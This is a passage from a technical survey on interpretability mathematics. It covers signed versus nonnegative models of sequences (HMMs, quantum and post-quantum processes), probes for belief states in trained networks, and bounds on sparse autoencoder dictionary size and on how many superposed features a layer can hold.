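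They then used the parts to produce heat maps of the pixels that influenced each decision. On VGG16, the best map located the relevant object better than older methods did, though an older method scored higher on a test that alters the most important pixels. But their gradient-based maps for VGG16 depend on a setting that ranges from 0, which gives the gradients of the monotone parts, to 0.5, which gives those of the original network. They set it to 0.4, so their results are weak evidence that the monotone parts are easy to read.

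## Do trained networks use representations that nonnegative models cannot match?

Mathematicians hand-built the small networks that use subtraction, so those networks don't show what ordinary training produces. For some artificial sources of text, theory gives the exact size of the smallest predictive model with and without negative numbers. Researchers can check what training produces by training a network to predict text from such a source and looking for either model in its activations.

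### Two descriptions of a sequence

A hidden Markov model (HMM) generates tokens from a machine with a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the machine emits a token and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. For each token x, a matrix T(x) lists these probabilities: the entry in row i and column j is the chance that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. If ⟨η| is the row of starting probabilities and |1⟩ is a column of ones, the probability of a sequence w = x₁x₂…xₗ is

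Pr(w) = ⟨η|T(w)|1⟩, where T(w) = T(x₁)T(x₂)…T(xₗ).

An observer who sees the tokens but not the hidden states can compute the row ⟨η|T(w) and divide it by Pr(w) to get the belief state. The belief state is easy to read because it gives the probability of each hidden state after w, such as "70% state A, 30% state B". It also contains all the information the past provides about the future.

A generalized HMM uses the same formula, but the row, the matrices and the column |1⟩ may all contain negative numbers. Only the result Pr(w) must be nonnegative, for every sequence w. The model's belief state is a list of signed numbers instead of probabilities.

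The probabilities Pr(uv) form a table with a row for each possible past u and a column for each possible continuation v. Each entry is the product of the row vector ⟨η|T(u) and the column vector T(v)|1⟩, so a model with r dimensions writes the table as a sum of r rank-one tables. The smallest signed model has as many dimensions as the table's rank. An HMM's factors have no negative entries, so it needs at least as many hidden states as the table's nonnegative rank.

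A nonnegative model may need more dimensions. As with the polygons, a shape with finitely many corners must fit between an inner shape made from the continuations and an outer shape set by the pasts. For an HMM, every matrix T(x) must also map this middle shape into itself.

### Quantum memory in between

Quantum memory corresponds to a third rank, the positive semidefinite rank. A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if it has no negative eigenvalues. The positive semidefinite rank of a table M is the smallest r for which we can assign an r×r positive semidefinite matrix Eᵢ to each row i and Fⱼ to each column j, so that Mᵢⱼ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A nonnegative factorization with r parts is the special case where all these matrices are diagonal, so the positive semidefinite rank is never larger than the nonnegative rank. The ordinary rank is at most r²,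 because each matrix has r² entries.

The table of squared distances (i − j)² separates the positive semidefinite rank from the nonnegative rank. We can use

Eᵢ = [[i², i], [i, 1]] and Fⱼ = [[1, −j], [−j, j²]].

The products of matching entries add up to i² − 2ij + j², so the positive semidefinite rank is two for any number of points, while the nonnegative rank keeps growing as points are added. De las Cuevas and colleagues note that the positive semidefinite rank can also grow without bound while the ordinary rank stays fixed, as it does for slack matrices of polygons, which have rank three. For the regular pentagon's slack matrix, the rank, positive semidefinite rank and nonnegative rank are 3, 4 and 5.

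The state of a quantum system is a positive semidefinite matrix, which is 2×2 for a qubit, the smallest quantum system. A quantum memory whose states are d×d matrices always has a signed model with at most d² dimensions.

| Model | Belief state | What must be nonnegative | Matching rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMM | A probability for each hidden state | Every entry | Nonnegative rank |
| Quantum | A positive semidefinite matrix | The eigenvalues of the matrices | Positive semidefinite rank |
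| Generalized HMM | A list of signed numbers | Only the final probabilities | Rank |

### Processes with no finite hidden Markov model

Every process with a finite HMM also has a finite quantum model, and every process with a finite quantum model also has a finite signed model. Earlier work had shown that some processes with a finite quantum model have no finite HMM. Fanizza, Lumbreras and Winter (2022), in *Quantum theory in finite dimension cannot explain every general process*, proved that some processes with a finite signed model have no finite quantum model. Physicists call these processes post-quantum.

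The FRDN process, which dates from around 1970 and is named for its authors' initials, has two tokens. Its signed model has four dimensions, and each b token rotates two of the four numbers by a fixed angle. The model has the same size whether or not the rotation ever repeats. A nonnegative matrix can sustain a rotation only by moving probability around a cycle of states. If the rotation first repeats after 1,000 steps, an HMM needs at least 1,000 hidden states, and if it never repeats, no finite number is enough.

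Fanizza and colleagues' post-quantum example, now called the Moon process, has three tokens and a signed model with only three dimensions. Token a resets the model. For any continuation v made up of b's and c's followed by an a, the column T(v)|1⟩ is, after scaling, a point on the curve y = eˣ. With the usual settings, each b moves the point right by 1 and each c moves it left by about 0.69. The ratio of these steps is irrational, so the points come arbitrarily close to every point on the curve. The inner and outer shapes therefore coincide, with this curve as their boundary, and no shape with finitely many corners fits between them. A quantum model would need a shape that finitely many polynomial inequalities can describe, and they can't describe an exponential curve.

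These results concern exact models. Fanizza and colleagues add noise to a family of one-qubit processes related to FRDN by randomizing the qubit with a small probability δ at each step. Some members of the family still need on the order of 1/√δ hidden states. This bound is finite, and reducing the noise a hundredfold raises it only tenfold. Fanizza and colleagues leave open how many states an approximate model needs.

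### Sequences of fixed length

For sequences of limited length, the gap is always finite. *Expressive power of tensor-network factorizations for probabilistic modeling* (Glasser, Sweke and colleagues, 2019) compares several kinds of tensor network, which multiply one matrix per token and may use different matrices at each position. Tensor networks are essentially HMMs if their entries are nonnegative, and correspond to generalized HMMs if their entries are signed. A third kind, the Born machine, squares the output of a signed network so that its probabilities cannot be negative. A fourth, the locally purified state, adds up several such squares, and for sequences of two tokens its size is the positive semidefinite rank.

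Glasser and colleagues prove that for some distributions over 2N bits, a Born machine of size two is enough but a nonnegative network needs size at least N. Squared distances again give an example. Suppose the first N bits encode a number i, the last N encode a number j, and the probability is proportional to (i − j)². The difference i − j can be computed bit by bit with two dimensions, and its square with three. At the midpoint between the two numbers' bits, a nonnegative model must factorize the whole table of squared distances. For eight bits, this is the 16-point table that needs eight parts, so the model needs at least eight hidden states there.

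Squaring can also require a much larger model. For some distributions, a nonnegative model needs only two hidden states, while the size of a real-valued Born machine must grow exponentially with N. The smallest signed network for a distribution is never larger than the smallest nonnegative one, but Glasser and colleagues note that it isn't clear how to keep all its probabilities nonnegative during training.

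In the squared-distance example, the number of hidden states need not grow with N if we accept an approximation. We can keep only the first few binary digits of i and j and replace the rest with coin flips. This hardly changes the distribution, and the number of hidden states then depends only on how many digits we keep. It is less clear whether this is possible in general. De las Cuevas and colleagues prove bounds that don't depend on the size of the table for some measures of error, but their bounds for the sum of absolute differences, a standard way to compare two distributions, grow with the table.

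Glasser and colleagues also fitted these models to six real data sets, including life histories from a Swiss household survey and voting records from the US Congress. Born machines and locally purified states fitted the training data significantly better than nonnegative networks of the same size. So negative numbers can help on ordinary data at small sizes, although networks of the same size here can have different numbers of parameters.

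### Looking for signed beliefs in neural networks

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on sequences from four processes. Mess3 is an HMM with three hidden states. Bloch Walk needs one qubit, and no finite HMM can generate it. The other two are FRDN, which has an angle that never repeats, and Moon.

The signed model of Bloch Walk has three dimensions, and its first number is always 1. With the settings Riechers and colleagues used, it gives these predictions:

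| Tokens so far | Belief state | Chance that the next token is 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| 2 | (1, 0.27, 0) | 25%, 25%, 26.9%, 23.1% |
| 2, 0 | (1, −0.26, 0.27) | 26.9%, 23.1%, 23.2%, 26.8% |

The second number measures how strongly the model favours token 2 over token 3, and the third does the same for 0 over 1. Seeing a 0 reverses the sign of the second number. This belief state isn't hard to read, even though it is not a list of probabilities.

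For each process, Riechers and colleagues trained a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and three kinds of recurrent network, which read one token at a time. All 16 networks had four layers of width 64 and were trained only to predict the next token in sequences of eight. For every possible context, the researchers joined the activations from all four layers into one list of numbers. They then looked for a single affine map (weighted sums plus constants) that turned these lists into the belief states of the smallest exact model.

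They fitted the same kind of map in two comparisons. The first replaced the target with the beliefs of a classical model that uses only the last three tokens. For Bloch Walk, this model has 64 states, the same as the width of a layer. The second used untrained networks with random weights.

The smallest exact model gave the lowest error for all four architectures and all four processes. On Bloch Walk, the error fell by more than 80% from the untrained network's value, mostly early in training, while the fit to the three-token model stayed poor. Riechers and colleagues also tested whether the map preserved the angles between belief states. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) for the transformer and the LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

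| Training data | Smallest exact model | Three-token classical model |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

On these small processes, trained networks represent the compact signed beliefs in a form that weighted sums can recover. An ordinary computer can store such a belief to limited precision because it consists of a few real numbers. The theorems rule out only finite models whose beliefs are probabilities over hidden states.

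### What the probes leave open

The experiments are weaker evidence that the networks do not use larger nonnegative models. Suppose a network represented the beliefs of an HMM with hundreds of states that closely approximated Bloch Walk. The HMM's predictions about the future are weighted sums of its beliefs, and the compact signed belief is a weighted sum of those predictions, so an affine map would recover the compact belief from this network too. The only evidence against this explanation is the poor fit to the three-token model, which is one of many possible classical approximations. That model also fits poorly on Mess3, where the network's beliefs match an ordinary HMM.

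In three of the four processes, the belief state carries the same information as the next-token probabilities. In Bloch Walk, the probability of token 0 minus the probability of token 1 is a fixed multiple of the third number. Similar conversions work for Mess3, and for Moon with the settings used. Any network that predicts the next token well must therefore contain nearly this information close to its output, however it computes it.

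FRDN avoids this problem, since its two tokens reveal only one number about a belief with more dimensions. But its belief depends only on how many b's have appeared since the last a, or since the start if there has been no a. Contexts of up to eight tokens produce at most 16 different beliefs, which a small classical counter can distinguish.

Short sequences also limit the claim. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a nonnegative model needs at most 4⁴ = 256 hidden states at any position to match the probability of every nine-token sequence exactly, including the final token to be predicted. It can remember the first four tokens, then choose the last four in advance while it emits the fifth. A nonnegative model of Bloch Walk needs infinitely many hidden states only when sequences can be arbitrarily long. A stronger test would use longer contexts and compare the network with the best HMM of each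 size.

### Evidence from language models

Later work has tested pretrained language models, but only on processes that have small HMMs. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) fed 20,000-token sequences from 40 HMMs to six open models with up to nine billion parameters. The models had no further training, so they had to infer each process from the sequence. Linear maps recovered the belief states with R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

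Balcells and colleagues also addressed two of the problems above. They chose three families of HMMs whose beliefs contain more than the next-token probabilities. In two families, the activations predicted the beliefs better than those probabilities could, and in the third the result depended on the settings. They then edited the activations to install a different belief, and the networks' predictions shifted towards those implied by the new belief. This suggests that the networks use the information, although they could not establish whether the part beyond the next token affects later predictions. Every process was an ordinary HMM, so the experiment does not test whether language models use signed beliefs where no small HMM exists.

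The results are less clear for natural text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on text with a hidden variable that switches among eight states. A linear map recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs about that variable. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for such beliefs in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, with no planted variable. The search found 13 groups of features arranged roughly like a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the shape that probabilities over hidden states would form. Only a few passed a test of whether position within the shape helps prediction, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary. The search looked for the shape of ordinary probabilities, so it was not designed to find signed or quantum beliefs.

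## Which part of the cost applies to sparse autoencoders?

The lower bounds on nonnegative rank don't apply to SAEs like the ones in that search, because an SAE's weights must be nonnegative but its atoms can have negative entries. Nonnegative weights alone require at most one extra atom. The other restriction on an SAE, that only a few atoms may be active at once, can require far more.

### One extra atom

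In d dimensions, every vector x is a sum, with nonnegative weights, of d + 1 atoms consisting of the d unit vectors, each 1 on one neuron and 0 on the others, and one atom that is −1 on every neuron. Let m be the size of the most negative entry of x, or zero if x has none. The last atom gets weight m, and unit vector i gets weight xᵢ + m, which is never negative. Entry i of the sum is then (xᵢ + m) − m = xᵢ.

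No dictionary of d atoms can do this, because its atoms would have to be linearly independent. Each vector would then have only one possible set of weights, and the negative of an atom would need a weight of −1.

In the plane, three unit vectors 120 degrees apart also work. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses them to store three colours in two dimensions. Red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). These vectors divide the plane into three sectors, and every vector in a sector is a nonnegative combination of the two that bound the sector.

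| Vector to rebuild | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Up, (0, 1) | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Left, (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Down, (0, −1) | 0.58 | 0 | 1.15 |

Because the three arrows add up to zero, raising all three weights by the same amount doesn't change the resulting vector. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red and a medium salmon therefore have the same vector. Allowing at most two active colours makes the weights unique but rules out salmon, which contains all three.

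In the earlier picture of a triangle fitted between two polygons, allowing atoms to have negative entries removes the outer polygon, so the triangle can be as large as needed.

Gillis and Kumar (2014) prove in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that if the weights must be nonnegative but the patterns may have any sign, the minimum number of patterns needed to rebuild a table is either its rank or its rank plus one. It equals the rank exactly when all the nonzero columns lie strictly on one side of some flat boundary through the origin. The nonzero columns of a nonnegative table always do, because their entries have a positive sum. So the subset table for 40 items, which needs at least 11 million nonnegative parts, needs only 821 signed patterns with nonnegative weights.

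Allowing errors doesn't change this much. Gillis and Kumar show that the best approximation with r signed patterns and nonnegative weights is at least as accurate as the best unrestricted approximation with r − 1 patterns. But finding the best approximation with nonnegative weights is NP-hard, even when r is one.

Many SAEs don't need the extra atom either. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) defines an SAE's output as a weighted sum of atoms plus a fixed bias vector. If each entry of the bias is the lowest activation recorded on that neuron, the d unit vectors can rebuild every recorded activation with nonnegative weights.

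Nonnegative weights can also help to identify the right atoms. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) train an autoencoder with a nonnegative hidden layer to reproduce linear mixtures of several sources exactly while keeping its weights and activity small. They prove a necessary and sufficient condition for each hidden neuron to encode a single source. Roughly, the sources must vary freely enough for extreme values of one to occur together with extreme values of another; otherwise, the best solution mixes them.

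But the d + 1 atoms above don't help a reader interpret the representation, because all but one are the original neurons, and up to d atoms can be active at once.

### Nonnegative parts of a ReLU layer

The bounds on nonnegative rank do apply if the atoms must be nonnegative too. This is possible for a layer of ReLU neurons, whose outputs are never negative. A 2019 thesis, *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, factorizes such layers in networks trained to recognize objects. One factor gives heat maps of the image regions that a layer encodes in a similar way. The regions tend to be meaningful parts of objects, which break down into smaller parts. Although the networks had learned only from labels for whole images, the heat maps matched or outperformed specialized methods at finding the same kind of object in several images.

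The thesis also uses nonnegative rank to measure a network's complexity. It argues that a network that generalizes well discards irrelevant details and maps similar inputs to similar activations, while one that memorizes individual examples can't simplify its inputs as much. It proves an upper bound on memorization in terms of nonnegative rank.

The cost can arise in such a layer. Suppose 768 ReLU neurons receive the position of a point inside a polygon with 768 sides, and each neuron outputs the point's distance from one side. If the inputs include all the corners, the table of activations contains the polygon's slack matrix, which has rank three. By the earlier bounds for polygons, this matrix needs at most 20 nonnegative parts if the polygon is regular and at least 78 if it is generic. Three signed atoms with nonnegative weights are enough in either case.

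Forbidding negative atoms multiplies the number of dimensions by at least 26 for the generic polygon. But this increase is relative to the rank, not the width of the layer, because the 768 neurons are themselves a valid set of parts.

### Few atoms at a time

Sparsity can force a dictionary to have far more atoms than the layer has neurons. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2018), in *On the Minimal Overcompleteness Allowing Universal Sparse Representation*, ask how many atoms a dictionary needs to approximate every d-dimensional vector using at most k of them. They measure the relative error ε, the length of the reconstruction error divided by the length of the vector. At ε = 0.5, the reconstruction misses 25% of the squared length.

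Their lower bound compares areas on the unit sphere, the set of all directions. Let N be the number of atoms and s = k/d.

1. Any k atoms span a flat subspace of at most k dimensions. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k atoms from N, so the dictionary offers at most that many subspaces.
2. The share of a random vector's squared length that lies in one such subspace is k/d on average, which is only 4% for k = 32 and d = 768. The probability that it reaches 1 − ε² is at most p = ((1 − ε²)/s)^(k/2) × (ε²/(1 − s))^((d−k)/2), provided that 1 − ε² is larger than k/d. This is also the largest share of the sphere that one subspace can cover.
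3. If the subspaces together cover the whole sphere, C(N, k) × p must be at least one.
4. C(N, k) is less than (eN/k)^k, where e ≈ 2.718. Taking the k-th root and rearranging gives

N > c × k(1/ε)^((d−k)/k), where c = (1/e) × √(s(1 − s)^((d−k)/k)/(1 − ε²)).

The correction factor c matters in practice, but the exponent (d − k)/k has a much larger effect. For a layer of 768 neurons and 75% of the squared length explained, the calculation is:

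| | k = 32 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent (d − k)/k | 23 | 11 |
| k × 2^exponent | 268 million | 131,072 |
| Correction factor c | 0.053 | 0.076 |
| Atoms needed, by the formula | 14.3 million | 9,960 |
| Exact share of the sphere near one subspace | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹⁷ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷¹ |
| Atoms needed, using the exact share | 18.2 million | 11,300 |

The last row uses exact values instead of the estimates in steps 2 and 4. Doubling the number of active atoms reduces the minimum dictionary size by a factor of about 1,600.

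The bounds in the table allow weights of either sign. Requiring nonnegative weights at most doubles the number of atoms needed, because we can add the negative of every atom to the dictionary and use it whenever the original atom would have a negative weight.

Mulayoff and Michaeli prove their upper bounds with a simple dictionary that also explains the exponent. They divide the neurons into k equal blocks, give each block its own atoms, and use one atom from each block. With k = 32, a block has 24 neurons, so a single atom has to closely match a direction in 24 dimensions. These directions form a 23-dimensional surface, and covering it takes on the order of (1/ε)²³ atoms. With k = 64, a block has 12 neurons and the exponent is 11.

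In large layers with the same ratio of k to d, such a dictionary can handle almost every direction with about 100 times the formula's minimum when k = 32 and about 50 times when k = 64. The exact requirement is therefore uncertain, but it clearly depends steeply on k.

Describing a random direction in 768 dimensions at this accuracy takes about 768 bits. Choosing 32 atoms from a dictionary of 18.2 million supplies 654 of those bits, or about 20 per atom, while choosing 64 from 11,300 supplies 565, or about 9 per atom. The weights have to supply the rest. Using fewer active atoms requires a larger dictionary because each choice has to supply more bits.

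An SAE is trained on its average error, so it may do badly on some vectors, but this barely lowers the number of atoms it needs. *Sparse Linear Representation* (Jeong and Kim, 2009) extends work by Fletcher and colleagues, using information theory to bound the average squared error for random vectors. The leading terms of the bound give about 13 million atoms for k = 32 and 9,000 for k = 64. *Performance Bounds on Sparse Representations Using Redundant Frames* (Akçakaya and Tarokh, 2007) had already proved a related tradeoff between sparsity, error and dictionary size for every dictionary.

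Jeong and Kim also show that their bound is essentially the best possible when the dictionary grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In that case, a greedy method reaches the bound. It picks the best single atom, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what remains.

At the other extreme, we need no extra dimensions if we accept a large enough error or allow enough active atoms. The k largest entries of a vector always account for at least k/d of its squared length, so the d unit vectors can explain that share with k active. To explain 75% of every vector with only the 768 unit vectors, up to 576 of them must be active.

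### What the bound measures in real activations

The figure of 18 million atoms applies to activations that point in all directions equally often. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that this is the hardest case. For any other distribution of directions, some dictionary of the same size succeeds at least as often.

Real activations need far fewer atoms than evenly spread ones would. The GPT-2 SAE described at the start captures 93% of the variance with about 65 of its 25,000 atoms active. If the activations were spread evenly over all directions, the formula would require at least 7.9 million atoms for the same accuracy and sparsity. The version of the formula for average error gives nearly the same number. The actual dictionary is more than 300 times smaller, so it must exploit a great deal of structure in the activations.

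This comparison doesn't show that the structure consists of concepts, because activations can also be easy to approximate when most of their variance lies in relatively few directions. For example, the activations might evenly fill only 200 of the 768 dimensions. With 32 active atoms and 75% of the squared length explained, the covering argument would then require fewer than 200 atoms, so it wouldn't prove that any extra dimensions are needed. PCA can find those 200 dimensions without identifying any concepts. A fairer test would compare the SAE with the bound for random data that have the same variance in each direction as the real activations.

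### Features that fill several dimensions

A dictionary can be small if each feature has a single direction, because it then needs only one atom per feature. But some features vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined activations in Llama 3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. The vectors for different ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week lay along smooth curves and surfaces, which researchers call feature manifolds. Moving an activation along a manifold, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly.

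An SAE can represent such a feature with a small group of atoms that are active together, or it can cover the feature's shape with many atoms that each handle one region. The first option needs only one more atom than the feature has dimensions. The second is a smaller version of the covering problem. The table shows how many atoms it takes to explain 75% of the squared length if the feature can point in any direction within its own dimensions.

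| Dimensions filled by the feature | Atoms if all may be active together | Atoms if only one may be active |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | at least 15 |
| 5 | 6 | at least 78 |
| 12 | 13 | at least 14,700 |
| 24 | 25 | at least 87 million |

The last column follows because an error of 0.5 allows an angle of at most 30 degrees between the vector and its atom. On a circle, each atom covers 60 degrees, so six are enough. In higher dimensions, the number of atoms needed is at least the area of the whole sphere divided by the area within 30 degrees of one atom. If a feature traces out only a D-dimensional surface, the number grows like (1/ε)^D as the error ε shrinks, even when the surface bends through a higher-dimensional space.

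SAEs sometimes add atoms even when a few would rebuild the feature perfectly. With the red, green and blue arrows above, the vector pointing left needs a weight of 1 on both green and blue, for a total of 2. A fourth atom pointing left would need a total weight of only 1. Many SAEs are trained with a penalty on the sum of the weights, so the extra atom reduces the penalty. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained such SAEs on points from a circle. The total loss kept falling slightly until the SAE had dozens of atoms for the circle.

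They then modelled how this affects the rest of the dictionary. They assumed that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that the loss on a manifold falls like n^(−β) as it receives n atoms. An SAE with a limited number of atoms, N, should put each new one wherever it reduces the total loss most. If β is larger than α, the common manifolds soon have enough atoms, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the number found grows only like N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of atoms that go to new features shrinks towards zero.

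One manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a manifold whose loss fell slowly, and every other feature needed just one atom. An SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other atoms went to the manifold. If n atoms cover a D-dimensional surface as efficiently as possible, with one active at a time, the squared error falls like n^(−2/D), so β is 2/D. With the simulation's α of 0.5, the problem would begin above four dimensions.

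Nobody has measured α and β for a language model, so it is unknown whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues found that when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction, the SAEs stopped adding useful atoms early. If features in real networks vary in strength like this, manifolds may not take many atoms from rarer features.

Bhalla and colleagues found more direct evidence that SAEs use more atoms than necessary. They trained five kinds of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1-8B, with 64 to 256 atoms active. For each manifold, they selected the atoms that explained the most variance, one at a time, and counted how many it took before the improvement stopped. The count was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. For calendar years, most SAEs had some atoms that responded to the last digit and others that responded to the decade. In principle,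 this kind of code can identify 100 years with 20 atoms, two of them active for each year.

No lower bound forces an SAE to use so many atoms on these manifolds. The manifolds occupy few dimensions, so a small group of atoms could represent each one well within the limit on active atoms. In experiments on artificial manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs formed such groups at an intermediate level of sparsity. With fewer active atoms, the SAEs broke the manifolds into pieces, and with more, they used redundant atoms. The right number of active atoms can also differ from one input to the next. Hindupur and colleagues note that a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest weights on every input, relies on the implicit assumption that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

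### Curvature and the limits of wider dictionaries

Researchers often describe an SAE's error by the formula L = A × N^(−α) + B, where N is the number of atoms in the dictionary. The exponent α measures how fast a larger dictionary reduces the error, and is unrelated to the α for feature frequencies above. B is the error that remains however large the dictionary becomes. For one layer of GPT-4, OpenAI researchers found α = 0.181 with 50 active atoms. At that rate, halving the error above B takes about 46 times as many atoms.

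In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used 844 published SAEs for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 to measure how this rate varies across layers. In the larger model, a single measure of the activations' curvature explained 93% of the variation in α among the 42 layers. Larger dictionaries helped less where the curvature was higher. But activations in high-curvature layers also tended to fill more dimensions, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

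To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds with 4 to 16 dimensions and varied their curvature independently. They trained SAEs with 32 active atoms and dictionaries of 256 to 4,096 atoms. For manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in α, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error remaining at the largest dictionary size, curvature explained 51% of the variation and dimension 23%.

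The SAEs rebuilt the flat manifolds almost perfectly, as expected from the d + 1 argument. A flat shape with 16 dimensions needs at most 17 atoms besides the bias, and these SAEs could use 32 at once. A curved shape bends out of the flat subspace that any 32 atoms span. Near a point where the subspace touches the shape, the gap grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from that point. More atoms allow smaller flat pieces, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

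Zaher and colleagues call the remaining error a geometric wall, but say their data don't show whether it persists for unlimited dictionaries. It can't persist for an ideal dictionary, because the upper bounds of Mulayoff and Michaeli imply that a large enough finite dictionary can make the error as small as desired, though not zero, even for activations spread evenly across all directions. Curvature can make that dictionary impractically large, and a trained SAE may fail to find it or to choose the right atoms from it.

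## How many sparse features fit in a layer and can still be read out?

The covering bound applies to activations that can point in any direction. A dictionary may also need extra atoms because of superposition. If a layer of d neurons stores m features that vary independently, a code with one coordinate per feature has m coordinates, whatever method produces it. That is m/d times as many dimensions as the layer has, so the maximum number of features the layer can store in superposition determines the largest possible increase. This maximum depends on k, the number of features active at once, and on the kind of decoder that reads them.

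### Interference between features

Suppose each feature's direction has length one. The simplest way to read a feature is to take the inner product of the activations with its direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This gives the feature's value plus interference from each other active feature, in proportion to how much the two directions overlap. Features with perpendicular directions don't interfere, but a layer of d neurons has at most d such directions.

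Ivanitskiy and colleagues use 50 directions in 25 dimensions, where every pair has an inner product of 1/7 or −1/7. The Welch bound, a classical inequality, shows that no set of 50 directions in 25 dimensions can have a smaller largest absolute inner product. If every feature is either on (1) or off (0), the readings can vary as follows.

| Features on | Highest possible reading when off | Lowest possible reading when on |
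|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/7 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 5/7 |
| 4 | 4/7 | 4/7 |

When at most three features are on, a threshold of 1/2 always separates them from the rest. If a fourth is on, an active feature and an inactive one can give the same reading, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that three is the exact limit for this arrangement. But most combinations are easier to separate than the worst one. In their illustration, six features are on and a threshold of 6/7 still picks out exactly those six.

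A large layer has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Garg and colleagues find them with a standard method, setting each entry of each direction to 1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip, where d is the number of neurons. The probability that two such directions have an inner product larger than μ in absolute value is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). A set of m directions has about m²/2 pairs, so if m is less than e^(dμ²/4), some set has every inner product between −μ and μ. For 768 neurons, this gives about 2,200 directions if μ is 0.2 and 32 million if μ is 0.3.

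But this count leaves out how interference adds up. If 50 other features are active and each can overlap with the feature we want to read by 0.3, the total interference could reach 15, while the feature itself contributes only 1.

### Decoding by search

A decoder that reads all the features together can do much better than one that reads each feature separately. Many lists of feature values can produce the same activations, and a method called basis pursuit selects the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This tends to be a list with few nonzero entries. In 2006 Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others showed that d = O(k log(m/k)) neurons are enough for basis pursuit to recover every k-sparse list exactly. Their work founded compressed sensing.

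Directions that are far apart can still give different lists of features the same activations. With the red, green and blue arrows above, all three features together give the same activations as none. To read out every k-sparse list, we need directions that never give two of these lists the same activations. The difference between two k-sparse lists has at most 2k nonzero entries, so it's enough that no list with 1 to 2k nonzero entries produces zero activations. Suitable random directions meet this condition because they approximately preserve the length of every 2k-sparse list. If they preserve it closely enough, basis pursuit finds the right list.

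Basis pursuit is nonlinear, since the list it finds for the sum of two activation vectors may not equal the sum of their lists. It also has to solve a new optimization problem for every input.

### One weighted sum per feature

A linear probe, a weighted sum that researchers fit to detect a feature, can't carry out such a search, and neither can a single neuron in the next layer. Garg and colleagues require one fixed weighted sum per feature to recover that feature's value with an error below ε, for every k-sparse list of values between −1 and 1. They prove that O(k² log m) neurons are enough and that Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)) are necessary.

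The random directions give the upper bound. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features cause total interference below ε. Setting μ = ε/k in the formula above gives d = 4k² ln m/ε². The number of neurons is quadratic in k because it grows like 1/μ², and μ has to shrink like 1/k.

The lower bound is harder to prove, because the weights that read a feature need not match its direction. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), so that they overlap by 0.6. The weights (1, −0.75) still read "cat" perfectly, because their inner product is 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction. Garg and colleagues therefore study the overlaps between the weights and the directions, since showing that some directions must overlap isn't enough.

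1. They form an m×m table whose entry (i, j) is the response of readout i to feature j. Its rank is at most d, because all the information passes through d neurons. Each diagonal entry is within ε of one.
2. Call an off-diagonal entry large if its size exceeds ε/k. No row can have 2k large entries. At least k of them would have the same sign, and turning on those k features would move the readout by more than ε, even though its own feature is off.
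3. A theorem by Noga Alon states that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If the table is n×n and no off-diagonal entry exceeds μ in size, the rank is at least a constant times log n/(μ² log(1/μ)). So if d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features contains two that interfere, meaning that one's readout has a large response to the other.
4. Now draw a network that links every interfering pair. Every group of that size contains a link, and Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of links that makes this possible. With that many links, some row must have at least 2k large entries, which contradicts step 2.

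For a million features with 50 active, the groups in step 3 have about 4,975 members, and the crowded row in step 4 has 100 large entries.

Garg and colleagues add one long vector to every feature's direction and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every readout. All the features then point in almost the same direction, as do all the readouts, and each feature is almost perpendicular to its own readout. Every value can still be read out with O(k² log m) neurons, so the angles between an SAE's atoms aren't enough to determine how much its features interfere. The construction depends on long vectors, because if all the vectors have length close to one and the error is small, each readout must nearly match its feature's direction.

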